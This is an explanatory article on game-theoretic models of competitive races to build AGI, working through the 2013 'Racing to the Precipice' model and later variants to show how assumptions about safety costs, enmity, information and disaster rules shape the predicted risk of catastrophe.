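# How models of the race to AGI represented safety effort and the probability of disaster

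## What a model of a race to AGI has to assume about safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that a careless first attempt could end in catastrophe. Since 2013, economists, philosophers and political scientists have used small mathematical models, known as race models, to study whether competition makes developers less careful.

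In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an obstacle to this: a firm may decide against holding back because it expects its competitors to carry on at full speed. Whether that reasoning is right depends on what a firm gives up by being cautious, how much its caution reduces the risk of disaster, and who else a disaster would harm. A modeller has to specify all three before calculating anything.

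A race model is a game in the mathematical sense. Its players are the developers, which may be firms, research teams or states, and each chooses how careful to be. Many models represent that choice as a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Others offer only two options, safe and unsafe, or let each developer choose a speed. Each player also has a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that player, which depends on what everybody chose. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is a prediction about where self-interested players end up, which may not be an outcome they like.

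### Two newspapers with the same tip

Journalists also face this problem. *The newsroom dilemma*, by Pant and Trombetta, studies two news outlets that can each publish a story at once or research it further. It mentions the *New York Post* cover of April 2013 that pointed to two innocent men as the Boston Marathon bombers. A much simpler game with invented numbers is enough to show how a race model works.

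Two newspapers receive the same tip. The first to print it earns 10, and the other drops the story and earns nothing. Checking the tip takes an evening, so a paper that skips the check always prints before one that does it. If both check or both skip the check, each comes first half the time. An unchecked story is false one time in five, and the paper that printed it then loses money to lawsuits and departing readers.

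Suppose a false story costs the paper 10, so that the expected loss on an unchecked story is 2. If both papers check, each earns 5 on average. If only one checks, it earns 0 and its rival earns 10 − 2 = 8. If both skip the check, each has an even chance of earning 8, or 4 on average. A paper therefore earns more by skipping whatever its rival does (8 rather than 5 if the rival checks, 4 rather than 0 if it doesn't). In the only Nash equilibrium, both papers skip the check and earn 4, although each would earn 5 if both checked.

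A larger penalty for a false story changes the outcome:

| Loss from a false story | Both check | One skips, one checks | Both skip | Nash equilibria (no randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 each | 8 and 0 | 4 each | both skip |
| 40 | 5 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each | both check, or both skip |
| 60 | 5 each | −2 and 0 | −1 each | both check |

The teams are equally greedy and competitive in all three rows. In the middle row, each team wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

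### What safety costs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several burdens that safety can place on an AI company. The company may have to spend money on testing and research, accept delays, or settle for lower performance, as with a self-driving car that is safer but slower because it has a speed limit. It may also lose revenue, for instance by declining to build a facial recognition system because of how customers might use it. A model simple enough to solve can usually include only one or two of these burdens.

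In some models, safety reduces performance, meaning how competitive a developer's system or project is after the developer has made its choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the Oxford report that began this literature, calculates performance by subtracting safety from capability. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a later model, uses a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers divide their spending between safety and performance.

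In other models, more safety means less speed, less computing power for other work, or a longer wait. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a careful developer has a fixed cost and also moves more slowly than a careless one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research, so more for one leaves less for the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the chance that an AGI is safe depend on how long the developer waits before deploying it, and that chance approaches certainty as the wait grows without limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms do no safety work themselves. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed pace whatever the firms do, and a firm can be careful only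 by holding back.

Safety work that only costs money doesn't change a developer's odds of winning, but safety work that reduces speed or performance gives the rival an advantage, so competition can directly affect how cautious developers are. Askell and colleagues point out that their argument requires only that spending on responsible development adds less to speed than other spending would, though it may still add some.

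A model of a race must also assume that moving faster brings an advantage. Companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research, learn from its customers and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and Askell and colleagues concede that these benefits may outweigh those of being first. They say their own analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Developers may also compete indefinitely to stay ahead of each other, with no finishing line, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's game, where a firm's profit at each moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

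How much a developer will sacrifice to win also depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, or e. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AGI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds safely. The difference between winning safely and watching a rival win safely is therefore e. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Values above 1 would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success, a case Armstrong and colleagues set aside. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic but gives the loser of a safe race 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Enmity can be plain hostility, which trust might reduce, while a winner's advantage may lie in the market or in military power and persist however friendly the teams become.

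### The disaster rule

Every race model also contains a disaster rule, the part that turns safety levels into a probability of disaster and determines who suffers it.

Modelers have to decide which competitors can cause a disaster. In the newspaper game, only the paper that prints first can print a falsehood. Armstrong and colleagues likewise assumed winner-only risk for AGI, explaining in a footnote that a team that reaches a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions has thereby won the race. This reasoning is sound if there is one decisive moment. It fits less well if several laboratories run dangerous systems at the same time, so Gan lets a catastrophe begin at any of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead and lasts as long as that firm's capability stays above the safety threshold.

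A model must also specify how precaution affects the probability of disaster. In the simplest version, a winner with safety level s avoids disaster with probability s. *To regulate or not* has many rounds of development, and the risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips its precautions, so a developer that skips them half the time runs half the risk of one that always does. Continuous-time models need a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent (e is the mathematical constant here, not enmity). He also separates the danger of having a system of a given strength in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. A pause in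 development removes only the danger of training. The danger from systems already in use continues, though it can shrink if safety research goes on.

The last part of the rule is who bears the loss, and a small change to it can matter a great deal. In *To regulate or not*, the setback falls on the careless developer, which loses its own gains. More often the disaster falls on every player. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 set-up all firms get 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise considers a disaster that affects all the competing states.

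Suppose the loss from a false story is still 60 but falls on both newspapers, because readers stop trusting the press in general. The expected loss on an unchecked story is now 12 for each paper, whichever of them printed it. If both skip the check, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5, minus the expected loss of 12, which makes −7. A paper that returns to checking gets −12, because its rival prints first and it loses any chance of the prize but still bears the expected loss. Both papers checking is an equilibrium, but so is both skipping, however large the loss becomes. When the loss fell only on the paper at fault, a loss of 60 was enough to make both check.

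Gan calls the part of the risk that a laboratory's speed imposes on others the "hazard externality". He separates it from the contest for the prize because either one alone could make laboratories hurry. The payoffs of his laboratories, and of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, include the loss of their own stakes or profits but not harm to the public. An equilibrium in such a model can be bad for the developers and much worse for everyone else.

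### Whether safety helps a developer win

Even in the harshest of these models, safety has some value because it protects the prize once a developer has won. It may or may not also make winning more likely. In the newspaper game it did not, since a check could only delay the story. In Pant and Trombetta's model, outlets also care about their reputation for good research, and readers can learn something about an outlet from the order in which the two publish. Competition may then push newspapers towards haste or towards more thorough work, depending on how much a scoop is worth.

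AI developers may have comparable reasons to invest in safety. Customers may pay more for a system they trust, and accidents can bring lawsuits and regulation and damage a developer's reputation. Askell and colleagues describe these incentives and explain that they may be weaker in AI than in older industries, because buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex system, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough failure would cause more damage than any company could pay for. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) represents these incentives with a single probability, the chance that outsiders discover a developer's neglect of safety. If they do, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing.

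A modeller can also define safety so that it always hurts competitiveness. If "safety" covers only precautions that do nothing for performance, then any precaution that helps a developer win counts as ordinary good engineering, and the rest take resources away from performance. This definition is coherent, but it makes "safety hurts competitiveness" true by definition rather than a discovery about AI. The open question is then how much of the effort that prevents disasters does nothing for performance.

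### Race to the bottom

In a "race to the bottom", one developer cuts its precautions to get ahead, the others cut theirs to keep up, and they all finish in roughly the same positions as before but with more dangerous systems. In a race model, this is an outcome the modeller may or may not find after solving the game, though writers on AI sometimes treat it as inherent to competition. The first row of the newspaper table contains a race to the bottom, the last row does not, and the middle row is inconclusive.

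Careful accounts of a race to the bottom on safety make it conditional. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, says that these dynamics emerge when safety becomes a competitive disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* derives the race to the bottom from the assumptions of the 2013 model, in which a firm that cuts its safety raises its chance of winning and so encourages its competitors to do the same. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. This is equivalent to raising the penalty in the newspaper game.

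In equilibrium, a race to the bottom on safety can still leave developers taking some precautions, though fewer than they would like. To measure the shortfall, a modeller needs a baseline, such as the care a developer would take with no rivals, or the level all developers would choose together under a common rule. These baselines can differ, so a finding that competition "reduces safety" is hard to interpret unless the paper states which baseline it uses.

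### Three meanings of "complements"

Economists call two things complements when more of one makes the other cheaper or more valuable. In discussions of AI races, the word can refer to any of three claims.

Some argue that safety raises performance, because a system that does what its users want is both safer and a better product. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 paper on the forum LessWrong, suggests that development teams may have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. If this is true of all the precautions that matter, the tradeoff disappears and a developer will invest in safety out of self-interest.

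A model can also assume that a laboratory with more capable AI gets more from each month of safety research, because it can use that AI to do the research. Gan's equations allow this, since the yield of safety research can rise or fall with capability, but his main calculations hold it constant. Even if the assumption is true, a laboratory could still lose ground by putting effort into safety.

Two developers' precautions are strategic complements if more care by one makes care more worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes care less worthwhile. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced these economic terms in 1985 in *Multimarket Oligopoly* to describe how firms respond to each other's prices and quantities. When safety levels vary continuously, precautions are complements for the first developer if the cross-derivative ∂²U₁/∂s₁∂s₂ is positive, where U₁ is its payoff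 and s₁ and s₂ are the two developers' safety levels. This means that a rise in the rival's safety increases what the developer gains from a little more safety of its own.

The original newspaper game, in which a false story hurts only the paper that printed it, passes a simple version of this test. With a loss of 40, checking raises a paper's payoff by 3 if the rival checks (5 instead of 2) and lowers it by 1 if the rival skips (0 instead of 1). With a loss of 10, checking lowers the payoff by 3 if the rival checks and by 4 if the rival skips, so each paper does better to skip whatever its rival does.

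So precautions can be strategic complements even when, as here, a check never helps a paper print first. The distinction between complements and substitutes matters most for a developer considering slowing down alone. If precautions are strategic complements, its restraint gives the others a reason to hold back too, though perhaps not a strong enough one. If they are strategic substitutes, the others become less careful in response. Gan warns that the response depends on how the prize is structured, and that rivals need not reinforce one laboratory's restraint.

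## The 2013 model that subtracted safety from capability

Armstrong and colleagues published *Racing to the Precipice* in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. A journal version followed in *AI & Society* in 2016. They designed the model for races to build AI, but thought it could apply to any technology race in which arriving first brings a large advantage. They assumed that fewer precautions mean a higher risk, without trying to explain what makes an AI dangerous.

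### The rules of the game

Each of n teams receives a random capability, c, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and µ. Each team then picks its safety level, s. Its performance, which Armstrong and colleagues call its score, is p = c − s, and the team with the highest performance builds the AI first.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, so its performance is 0.2. A rival with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3 has a performance of 0.3, so the weaker and more careless team wins. Its AI then works safely with probability 0.3 and causes a disaster with probability 0.7.

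A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. If the winner has safety level s, its expected payoff is s and every other team's is (1 − e)s. The gain from winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is therefore es. This gain is the incentive to cut precautions, and it shrinks as the race becomes more dangerous, because winning is worth little when the race will probably end in disaster.

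If every team cuts its safety by the same amount, the only effect is a higher risk, because the order of finish stays the same. All the teams would therefore be better off if everyone chose total safety, and a team with no rivals would choose it too. Competition accounts for all of the risk in this model, whichever of these two cases is the baseline.

### The weight of capability

Capabilities range from 0 to µ and safety levels from 0 to 1, so µ determines how much a team can change its position by taking risks. If µ is 10, two teams will typically be several units apart, and a team that drops every precaution gains at most one unit. If µ is 0.1, no team starts more than 0.1 units ahead, so a small cut in safety is enough to overtake any rival.

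*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets µ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. But only differences in performance affect who wins, so a breakthrough that added 5 to every team's capability would not change their relative positions or the risk. µ therefore measures how far apart the teams' capabilities are likely to be, compared with the advantage a team can get by abandoning safety.

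The parameter µ also reflects how much performance a team loses by adding safety. If each unit of safety reduced performance by only half a unit, the teams would rank the same as if it reduced performance by a full unit and every capability were twice as large. Halving the performance lost to safety is therefore equivalent to doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate µ for AI or any other technology.

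### Teams that know nothing about capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so every team faces the same decision. In a symmetric equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find s, suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. The chance that the top two teams finish that close together is about nε/µ, and any given team has a 1/n chance of being the runner-up, so the cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth es, so the expected gain is about esε/µ.

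The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses total safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both choose a safety level of 1/2. If both were at 0.6, a team that cut its level by a small amount ε would gain 0.6ε and lose 0.5ε, so it would cut. If both were at 0.4, the same cut would gain it 0.4ε and lose it 0.5ε, so it would choose more safety.

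### Teams that know only their own capability

With private information, a team can base its safety level on its own capability, x, so its choice becomes a function, s(x). Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always has higher performance, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins. A team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals have less.

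If the team cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. How many depends on how quickly performance rises with capability. One more unit of capability adds 1 − s′(x) to performance, where s′(x) is the slope of the safety function, so the cut carries the team past rivals with up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capability. Its chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹).

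Multiplying this by es gives the gain. The loss is ε times the chance of winning anyway, ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting them equal and cancelling the common terms leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through the origin, s(x) = kx, satisfies this equation if e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, which gives k = 1/(en − e + 1). Each team therefore chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or total safety if that is more than 1.

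With two teams and e = 1, this rule is s = x/2. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team takes more risk because it seldom wins, so it seldom faces the danger it creates, and a small cut in safety still improves its chances of winning.

### Teams that know everyone's capability

With public information, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and can then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will overtake if

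s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. With more care it would lose the race, and with less it would still win but with a more dangerous AI. So it chooses Δ/e, or total safety if its advantage is at least e.

The runner-up's choice of safety level never affects the risk directly, because the runner-up doesn't build the AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that it chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety level, so when e = 1 it takes no precautions and still loses. The leader cuts corners because of the threat from a reckless rival close behind.

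### The probability of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging the winner's probability of disaster over all possible random capabilities. When µ is small, the most capable of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1) and an average advantage over the runner-up of µ/(n + 1). Dividing these averages by the factors in the equilibrium rules gives the winner's average safety level, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk. For larger µ, some winners reach total safety, and the formulas change.

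| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk when µ is small | µ counts as large from | Risk when µ is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en | 0 |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Some examples show how these formulas behave:

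| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

These are high probabilities for what the players regard as the worst result. They show how far the incentives can push teams toward a disaster they all want to avoid, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e. In the top row, two teams with no information each have an expected payoff of 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both chose total safety.

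The risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, so a team can win the race with the slightest cut in safety, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

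### Enmity

Lower enmity also reduces the risk in all three cases, because it shrinks es, the gain from winning. With no information or public information, the risk depends on µ and e only through their ratio, so halving e lowers the risk as much as doubling µ.

Under private information, there is still a substantial risk when the teams hardly care who wins. With two teams and µ = 1, the formula gives a risk of 2/3 at e = 1, which falls only to 1/3 as e approaches 0. At such low enmity, all teams end up with nearly the same performance, so a team that became more careful would probably lose to one that is both less capable and less careful. A team can therefore hold back on safety because it doubts its rivals' precautions, even if it doesn't mind them winning.

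Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. With enough coordination, teams might also agree to take more precautions than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

A contract could have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to the 2013 model, under which the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. The parameter e_wc measures how much firms dislike these donations, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge leaves the game's structure unchanged but multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc). If firms pledge half their profits and e_wc is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. For two teams with public information and µ = 1, that lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to about 49 percent.

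The benefit depends on the winner keeping its promise. In their windfall paper, Bova, Müller and Harack let the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed it. They acknowledge that a firm with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. The pledge is hardest to enforce against the kind of winner the 2013 model describes.

### The number of teams

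With no information, extra teams make the race more dangerous. As the derivation showed, the amount by which a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning doesn't depend on the number of teams. But the team's expected loss from the cut shrinks as teams are added, because the cut hurts it only when it would have won anyway, which happens less often in a larger field. With public information, a larger field also means that the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability, so the leader has less room to be careful.

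Private information is again an exception, because adding teams can make disaster less likely. With more rivals, each team is less careful at any given capability, but the winner is also more likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams take fewer risks. The second effect is stronger when µ is large enough. At e = 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two until µ reaches about 3.8, and safer after that. At µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

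Armstrong and colleagues write that at low µ, extra teams will "certainly worsen the situation" when information is private. Their formula doesn't quite support this. If enmity is below 1/7, adding a third team to a two-team race reduces the risk even at low µ, because teams that barely mind losing hardly react to another rival. With enmity at 0.1 and µ at 1, the risk falls from about 39 to 37.5 percent.

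"Racing to the Precipice" nevertheless recommends encouraging groups to merge. It treats splitting up teams as useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow be kept from knowing each other's capabilities.

### Does information make the race more dangerous?

The paper's best-known result, stated in its abstract, is that the danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a term Bostrom introduced in 2011 for harm that comes from true information.

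Having no information is the safest of the model's three cases. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, teams with no information each choose a safety level of 1/2. When each team knows its own capability x, it chooses x/2, so the strongest possible team still chooses 1/2 and any weaker team chooses less.

The comparison between private and public information is less clear, and the body of the report is more cautious about it than the abstract. At maximum enmity, public information is at least as dangerous as private information. When enmity is lower and µ is low, public information can be safer, as in the last row of the table, where the risk falls from 7/9 to 2/3 when teams learn each other's capabilities.

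At high µ, disaster is much more likely when information is public than when it is private. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 9.7 percent with public information and 1.3 percent with private information. A team with private information takes risks only if its capability is below 2. Since the stronger team wins, the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is less than 1 behind, however capable they both are, which happens 19 percent of the time. As µ grows, the risk with n teams falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ if information is private, but only in proportion to 1/µ if it is public.

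Armstrong and colleagues infer that teams should share information when µ and enmity are low and keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest performance wins every time, by however small a margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it for a race between two states. In their version, state 1 wins with probability

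e^(mp₁) / (e^(mp₁) + e^(mp₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the states' performances, m is the decisiveness of the race and e is here the mathematical constant. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the equilibrium with public information approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues found, so the 2013 model is the extreme case in which luck plays no part.

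No information is at least as safe as private information for every value of m. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is decisive enough. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this happens above about m = 6. Below that point, a state that can see it is close behind gains too little from cutting corners, and a state that can see it is far behind stops trying. Even in the extreme case, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent for both private and public information at these same values, so knowledge of rivals doesn't always add to the danger.

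Whether information about rivals is dangerous therefore depends on how predictable the research is, which may change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that early atomic research was not very decisive. Estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it put far more money into the project.

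The paper also uses the missile and space races as illustrations. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without proving its claims. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public proof that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months.

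These cases fit the model's logic but are weak evidence for it. They show states spending more and moving faster when they believed they were behind or nearly level, but not how much those states reduced their precautions, which is what the model is about. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their results and did not test those results against a larger set of races.

A commenter in *AI arms race* raises another doubt about the claim that knowing one's own progress is dangerous. If that knowledge convinced a laboratory's leaders that their current work posed an existential risk, they might invest far more in safety. This can't happen in the 2013 model, because every team already knows exactly how dangerous a given safety level is and learns only where it stands in the race.

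### What the subtraction builds in

The formula p = c − s is simple enough to make all these results possible, and it contains several assumptions about the world.

In the model, a team receives its capability, c, before the game starts and can't increase it by hiring researchers, raising money or acquiring computers, so cutting safety is its only way to improve its chances of winning. A developer with other ways to compete might use those instead, or might cut safety to fund them, and the formula can't be used to predict which. The model also fixes the number of teams, although a team with poor prospects might prefer not to enter.

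Emery-Xu and colleagues keep capability fixed, arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets greatly. This is hard to reconcile with their own report that US spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. They suggest that a later model could let states choose how much to spend on capability and on safety, or stay out of the race.

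In the 2013 model, the only benefit of safety is avoiding a disaster. Customers don't prefer a safer product, no regulator stops a careless team, and precautions don't make a team's AI work better. Any safety level above 0 lowers the team's performance. The model therefore excludes races in which some precautions help a team win. Later models allow for such races by changing how much performance a team loses to safety, or even by letting safety improve performance.

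In the model, safety also reduces performance at a constant rate. Raising s from 0 to 0.1 lowers performance by a tenth of a unit, as does raising it from 0.9 to 1, and each step lowers the winner's chance of disaster by ten percentage points. In practice, a team would probably start with effective precautions that sacrifice little performance, then have to give up more performance for each further reduction in risk. Rescaling µ, as described above, can account for a different rate, but not for one that changes as s rises.

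Near µ = 0, the model predicts that equally capable teams will abandon every precaution, even those that barely reduce performance. Any safety effort lowers performance, and a tiny advantage in performance decides the race. If some precautions had no effect on performance, even the most competitive teams would keep them. The prediction of zero safety therefore comes as much from subtracting safety from capability as from competition.

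### What Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, mostly in footnotes. The model gives teams either perfect knowledge of capabilities or none, but their information might be vague or uncertain. It gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but enmity might differ between pairs. There might also be uncertainty about how safe a project is and how it will turn out. Armstrong and colleagues considered the simple model "enough to gain useful insights".

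They also admit that it may seem odd for teams not to know their own capabilities, but defend the case by comparing it with AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources and knowledge but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the same case as a lower bound on what states know, since real states are likely to have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. A race is therefore likely to move out of this case, the safest of the three, as the research advances.

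The model also leaves out change over time. Armstrong and colleagues describe how the equilibrium might come about, with each team reducing its safety a little in response to the others until nobody wants to go further. But in the mathematics, all teams choose once, at the same moment, and the race is then decided. They mention a dynamic version as a possible refinement, and the commenter in *AI arms race* similarly objects that a laboratory's investment in safety may change radically over time. A team in the model can't slow down when it sees danger or respond to a rival's restraint, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 game can by changing their speed at any date.

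When Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2016, they qualified the abstract to say that the model points to ways of making AI development safer if its results hold in more realistic models.

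## Treating the chance of disaster as one minus safety

Under the 2013 disaster rule, the winning team's AI works safely with probability s, which is that team's safety level. With probability 1 − s, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with 0.

Armstrong and colleagues offer no evidence for this rule, and on its own it needs none, because it only defines s. A safety level of 0.7 is whatever amount of precaution gives the AI a 70% chance of working safely. It doesn't correspond to a number of tests, engineers or months, and nobody could measure it by visiting a laboratory. The rule becomes a claim about the world only when combined with p = c − s, which sets how much performance a team gives up at each level of s.

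### Other links between precaution and success

The variable s could instead measure only the performance a team gives up for safety, with f(s) as the probability that a team that wins with that level of precaution avoids disaster. The 2013 rule is the special case f(s) = s. The calculations below are illustrations that do not come from Armstrong and colleagues, and they cover the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

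The equilibrium follows from the same reasoning as in the original derivation. If one of n equally careful teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its expected gain is now εef(s)/µ, because an extra win is worth e × f(s). Its expected loss is εf′(s)/n, where f′(s) is the slope of f. At equilibrium the two are equal:

f(s)/f′(s) = µ/(en).

The left side is large when an AI is already fairly safe and more precaution would add little, which is when a team has the most reason to cut precautions. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the right side is 1/2.

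The table below solves the equation for four versions of f. The last comes from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In that model, s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so s = 3 means odds of three to one, or a probability of 3/4, and no finite amount of safety rules out disaster.

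| Probability of success, f(s) | Performance given up for 50% success | Performance given up for 90% success | Equilibrium s | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 − (1 − s)² | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 38% |
| s² | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| s/(1 + s) | 1 | 9 | 0.37 | 73% |

With f(s) = 1 − (1 − s)², the first precautions remove most of the danger and later ones remove less and less, as might happen with routine tests that catch the most common failures. The equilibrium condition becomes s² − 3s + 1 = 0, so s ≈ 0.38. The teams give up less performance than in the original model and still build a safer AI.

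With f(s) = s², a little precaution achieves almost nothing and the last increases in s help most. This function would suit a containment system that fails if it has any sizeable gap. Reaching any given chance of success between 0 and 1 means giving up more performance than in the original model. Both teams still choose total safety, because cutting s from 1 to 0.99 lowers the chance of success by about 0.02, twice as much as under the 2013 rule, and the small gain in the chance of winning doesn't make up for it.

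That result depends on µ. At µ = 0.2, where teams are closer together and a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals, the risk is 90 percent under the 2013 rule, 82 percent with 1 − (1 − s)² and 96 percent with s². Diminishing returns don't guarantee a safer race either. The odds formula also has them, but the effort needed for success rises so quickly that the risk reaches 73 percent. Since nobody has measured f for AGI, the 2013 figure of 50 percent is one of several possible answers for the same two teams.

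### When any team's AI can cause the disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that two teams both finish their AIs, and that each AI fails independently with probability 1 − s. This calculation, also an illustration, keeps f(s) = s and the assumption that teams know nothing about capabilities.

Everyone now escapes disaster only if both AIs work, which happens with probability s₁s₂. If q is the first team's chance of winning, its payoff is

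s₁s₂(1 − e + eq).

When both teams choose safety level s, a team that cuts its level by ε gains es²ε/µ from a better chance of winning and loses s(1 − e/2)ε from a greater chance of disaster. Setting these equal gives s = µ(1/e − 1/2). With e = 0.8 and µ = 1, each team chooses 0.75, compared with 0.625 when only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster.

The teams are more careful because a failure of their own AI now hurts them even when they lose. At e = 0.8, it would destroy the 0.2 that a loser gets from a rival's safe success. Total risk still rises from 37.5 percent to about 44 percent, because both AIs have to work and the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If both teams had stayed at 0.625, the risk would have been 61 percent, so the extra care offsets most of the added danger.

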